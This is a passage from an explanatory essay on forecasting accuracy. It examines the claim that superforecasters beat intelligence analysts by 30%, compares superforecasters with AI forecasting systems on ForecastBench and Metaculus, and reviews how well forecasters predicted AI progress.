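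### The 30% claim

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications and other secret data. He attributed part of his account to an unnamed participant in the project. Others have since repeated the figure, including in slides from the business school INSEAD (2023).

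The usual evidence for it is an unpublished paper by the IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. They compared the project with the classified Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) on 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. The ICPM had a Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method had 0.15, an improvement of 34.7%. The paper can't be the source of Ignatius's figure, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared.

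It also did not test superforecasters by themselves. The winning method, called "all surveys logit", used forecasts from people who entered probabilities directly instead of trading on a market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say these people included both regular forecasters and superforecasters. Tim Oliver, commenting on the forum about the public data, put the mix at thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The method weighted recent forecasts by each person's record, expertise and test results, then extremized the combined forecast.

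Koehler and his co-author acknowledged that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They also wrote that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Their best indirect evidence is that a superforecaster market did about as well as "all surveys logit" in the following year. But that comparison did not include the ICPM, and the lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that the two methods were equally accurate.

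The research consultancy Arb raised a further problem with Goldstein's paper in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Goldstein's team picked "all surveys logit" as the best of many methods after seeing the results, which tends to favor a lucky one. The team replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, so luck in the choice probably explains little. Two other results in Goldstein's paper matter more: the simple average of the project's forecasters was notably worse than the ICPM, and the project's own prediction market was about as accurate as the ICPM.

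Arb therefore attributes part of the gap to the aggregation method. If the analysts had entered probabilities and a good algorithm had combined them, they might have closed much of the gap. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* reports an experiment that gives this some support. Traders had to state their own probability before each trade, and a combination of those probabilities was at least as accurate as the market price.

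The fourth-year results in *Crowd Prediction Systems* suggest that the people mattered more. Among ordinary forecasters, direct forecasts combined by the full algorithm scored only 6% better than a market, 0.203 against 0.215. Superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 27% better than that market. In the year of Goldstein's comparison, all the active superforecasters entered probabilities directly instead of using the project's markets. Much of the 34.7% may therefore have come from a few dozen superforecasters, whose forecasts the algorithm weighted more heavily. If so, the popular version of the claim is closer to the truth than the study itself can show.

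Thin trading is another possible explanation, since a price can stay wrong when few people trade to correct it. Samotin and colleagues report that the ICPM received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people between 2010 and 2020, or about 19,000 a year. One of the project's markets took about 44,000 orders in nine months. But the project's market did no better than the ICPM in Goldstein's comparison, so thin trading can't be the whole explanation unless the analysts' secret information made up for it.

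Incentives also differed. The project gave active forecasters a $250 gift certificate that season, regardless of accuracy, while ICPM traders played for points. The project's forecasters competed on the same kind of score Goldstein used for the comparison, whereas the traders were trying to make a profit. The analysts may also have trusted secret information too much because it was secret, or treated the market as a break from their real work and traded on subjects they knew little about. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributed.

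Even a fair win over the ICPM would not be a win over the reports that intelligence agencies write. A 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner concluded that the ICPM was more accurate than such reports, but the reports rarely gave numbers, so five outside analysts had to infer probabilities from them. Mandel (2019) disputes the conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. The five analysts' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the result depends heavily on who inferred the probabilities.

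### Koehler's first places

According to NonProphets, Koehler led the ICPM and the superforecaster market at the same time. The superforecaster market opened only in the tournament's fourth year, so this can't have happened before 2014. It had 122 traders that season, all of whom had already placed in the top 2% of a group.

Atanasov and colleagues measured how consistent such rankings are. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between one year's rank and the next was 0.20 for people who traded on markets and 0.38 for people who entered probabilities directly. But the best traders did as well as other new superforecasters when they later joined the elite teams. Koehler's rankings are therefore good evidence that he was a strong forecaster, but not good evidence that he was better than whoever came second.

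Koehler's rankings can't show which platform was more accurate, because a rank only compares a trader with others on the same market. They also can't show how much classified information helps. Koehler had access to it while he led both markets, so his success on the open one doesn't show how he would have done without it. Measuring its effect would require scores on the same questions from forecasters of similar ability, some with access and some without.

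## Human judgment compared with models and AI

The ACE tournament mostly compared people with other people, but in the 2020 interview Koehler also compared them with models. He told Gossett that modeling explains well how a virus moves through an "unconstrained herd". Once there are mask mandates and stay-at-home orders, people can choose whether to comply, and Koehler thought smart forecasters who had read the models began to add value at that point.

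Compliance matters so much because small differences in behavior compound as an infection spreads. If each infected person infects 1.3 others, one case leads to about 14 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If people are slightly more careful and the figure is 1.1, it leads to only 2.6, about a fifth as many. A model can account for behavior only with an estimate of how people will behave, and in April 2020 there was little experience to base one on.

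Koehler's hypothesis is therefore about adding human judgment to models. It doesn't say that people could do without them.

### The California forecast

His example was the forecast of California's COVID-19 deaths. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance to the range from 3,900 to 19,000, and the count was 6,082. If they spread the other 50% evenly over the remaining four ranges, their Brier score was 0.31. Someone who gave all five ranges equal odds would have scored 0.80. The forecast was much better than a blind guess, but a blind guess was easy to beat, because by late April anyone who looked up the deaths so far could probably have ruled out some of the ranges.

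The winning range was also very wide, with a top nearly five times its bottom. The actual count was about a seventh of the way up the range. A forecaster who expected 6,000 deaths and one who expected 18,000 would both have chosen this range, but the second would have been wrong by a factor of three.

More importantly, Gossett doesn't give any model's probabilities for the same five ranges. The example can't show that people improved on the models, because that would require comparing the models' scores with those of people who had read the models' forecasts, over many questions.

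Koehler was also doubtful about computer models of human behavior in general. In July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, he said they had "some distance to travel" before they could correctly predict what people would do in complicated situations. Tetlock had a similar view at the time. In a podcast that Gossett quotes, he contrasted screening credit card applicants, where past cases are plentiful, with the Syrian civil war or a settlement on Mars, for which "base rates are elusive".

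### AI forecasters in 2026

The best evidence on how well AI models now forecast is from ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It asks about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Half of the score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

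In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, gets forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Good Judgment's superforecasters had taken a similar approach to COVID-19, dividing the problem into several questions and pooling their answers.

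Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the scores on the benchmark's scale, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The last column converts them to approximate Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Benchmark score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.19 |
| Best specialized AI system | 68.8 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.28 |
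| Language models without special tuning | over 61 | about 0.30 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.50 |

A test of whether Cassi's system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

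The human score also comes from forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024, and today's systems answer different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas discussion and updating are essential to the service the company sells. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the tournament's experiments support it, since teams did better than individuals and frequent updaters did better than infrequent ones. AI systems can also update every day, so a fairer contest might improve both sides' results.

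Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Market questions often involve one-off events, so they are closer to what Koehler was talking about. But the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price, and a system could do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of August 2026, no forecaster on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the price, after allowing for the hundreds of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The market questions are therefore a poor test of independent judgment, whether human or artificial.

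Good Judgment argues that its superforecasters beat prediction markets. Its best recent example is *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which reports that their forecasts for 16 races had an average Brier score of 0.086 the day before the election, against 0.101 for Polymarket. The company did the scoring itself with one race still undecided, though it says the superforecasters would lead whichever way that race went. They had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. One correct opinion about the national mood could explain much of the superforecasters' lead.

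A second test has the advantage that people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

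The best people still have an advantage as individuals, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Choosing good bots also matters, because a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters. That's true, but they are skilled people who used to beat the bots by a wide margin. Good Judgment itself cited the professionals' large lead in July as evidence for human forecasters, but the results published since then have removed that support.

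The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the question, but his reasons bear directly on Koehler's hypothesis.

De Neufville still thinks that AI systems have worse judgment than people, but he now believes judgment matters less than he once thought, because people often use it in place of research they don't have time to do. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. If he is right, an AI system could predict whether people will obey a stay-at-home order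 by looking up how people responded to hundreds of earlier orders, without needing a person's feel for the answer. This would help less with a new kind of order. De Neufville also says that the systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

### Conditional questions and sparse data

Koehler's pandemic example raises the subject of conditional forecasts, on which AI forecasters have had little testing. A government deciding on a stay-at-home order wants to know how many people will die if it issues the order and how many if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the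 top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government. Suppose an order cuts deaths by 30%, from 10,000 to 7,000 in a severe outbreak and from 2,000 to 1,400 in a mild one. Half of outbreaks are severe, and governments issue the order in 90% of severe outbreaks but only 10% of mild ones. The correct forecast is then 6,440 deaths if there is an order and 2,800 if there isn't. The order seems to more than double deaths because governments issue it mostly in severe outbreaks.

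The government needs a causal forecast, which compares the same outbreak with and without the order. Alexander suggests that AI systems could approach this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine. No study has shown how well this works. In the real world, researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

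Hatch says nobody has run a direct contest on the hardest cases his company handles, such as geopolitics and the behavior of institutions, where data are sparse. The Metaculus contests include some questions about world events, but only ones that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026, which would fix the outdated comparison, but not necessarily the choice of questions.

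### Forecasting AI itself

Few people expected AI forecasters to catch up so soon. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, recall a podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Superforecasters have made the same kind of mistake about AI progress more generally. (There is no record of Koehler's own forecasts on the subject.)

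The clearest evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity and related trends. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group had given to the level AI reached.

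| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But they all depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count one large mistake than four. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 but which cost $7.50.

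Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. Their accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so it doesn't show whose estimate of the danger from AI is more trustworthy.

By 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster AI progress than experts did on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. The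 superforecasters' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047.

Their short-term forecasts still seem to have been too low. The survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. Less than three weeks later, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

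Over nine months, superforecasters who answered both surveys raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, about twice the experts' increase. But if their forecasts of AI keep moving in the same direction, they are probably updating too slowly, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now.

### When the base rate is out of date

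Forecasting from base rates, or how often something has happened before, works badly when the pace of change shifts. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems that a foundation chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them in 26 years, a base rate of about 4% a year. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their estimate was close to that rate. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September.

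Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. His own forecasts had also been too cautious. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace between the old and new ones, but the faster pace continued.

The error from such a compromise grows quickly. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today, and the length of those tasks had been doubling every seven months but recently began doubling every four.

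| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Old trend (seven months) | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| Halfway between (five and a half months) | 4.5 hours | 21 hours |
| New trend (four months) | 8 hours | 64 hours |

If the new trend holds, the compromise is too low by almost half after one year and by two-thirds after two.

Defenders of the outside view can reply that the problem is the choice of base rate. A forecaster can ask how often a steady trend has continued, instead of how often AI has reached some level before. The 2022 tournament gives this some support. Neither individual forecasters nor their median beat a simple program that extended the current trend, though the institute notes that many of the questions involved slow-moving quantities. Todd also warns against reading such trends as straight lines. When a score doubles at regular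 intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%.

This helps, but the forecaster still has to choose a trend, much as she had to choose which ceasefires to count. In early 2025, both the old pace and the new one were reasonable choices. Trends also end. In one coding test described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score started the year at 72%. Many forecasters expected it to reach around 90%, but it finished closer to 80%.

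Forecasters also need something to measure before they can extend a trend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's abilities well did so largely by taking trend graphs seriously, and that their forecasts of politics and culture were much worse. The graphs will be less useful for predicting AI's effects as those effects come to depend more on how governments and the public respond.
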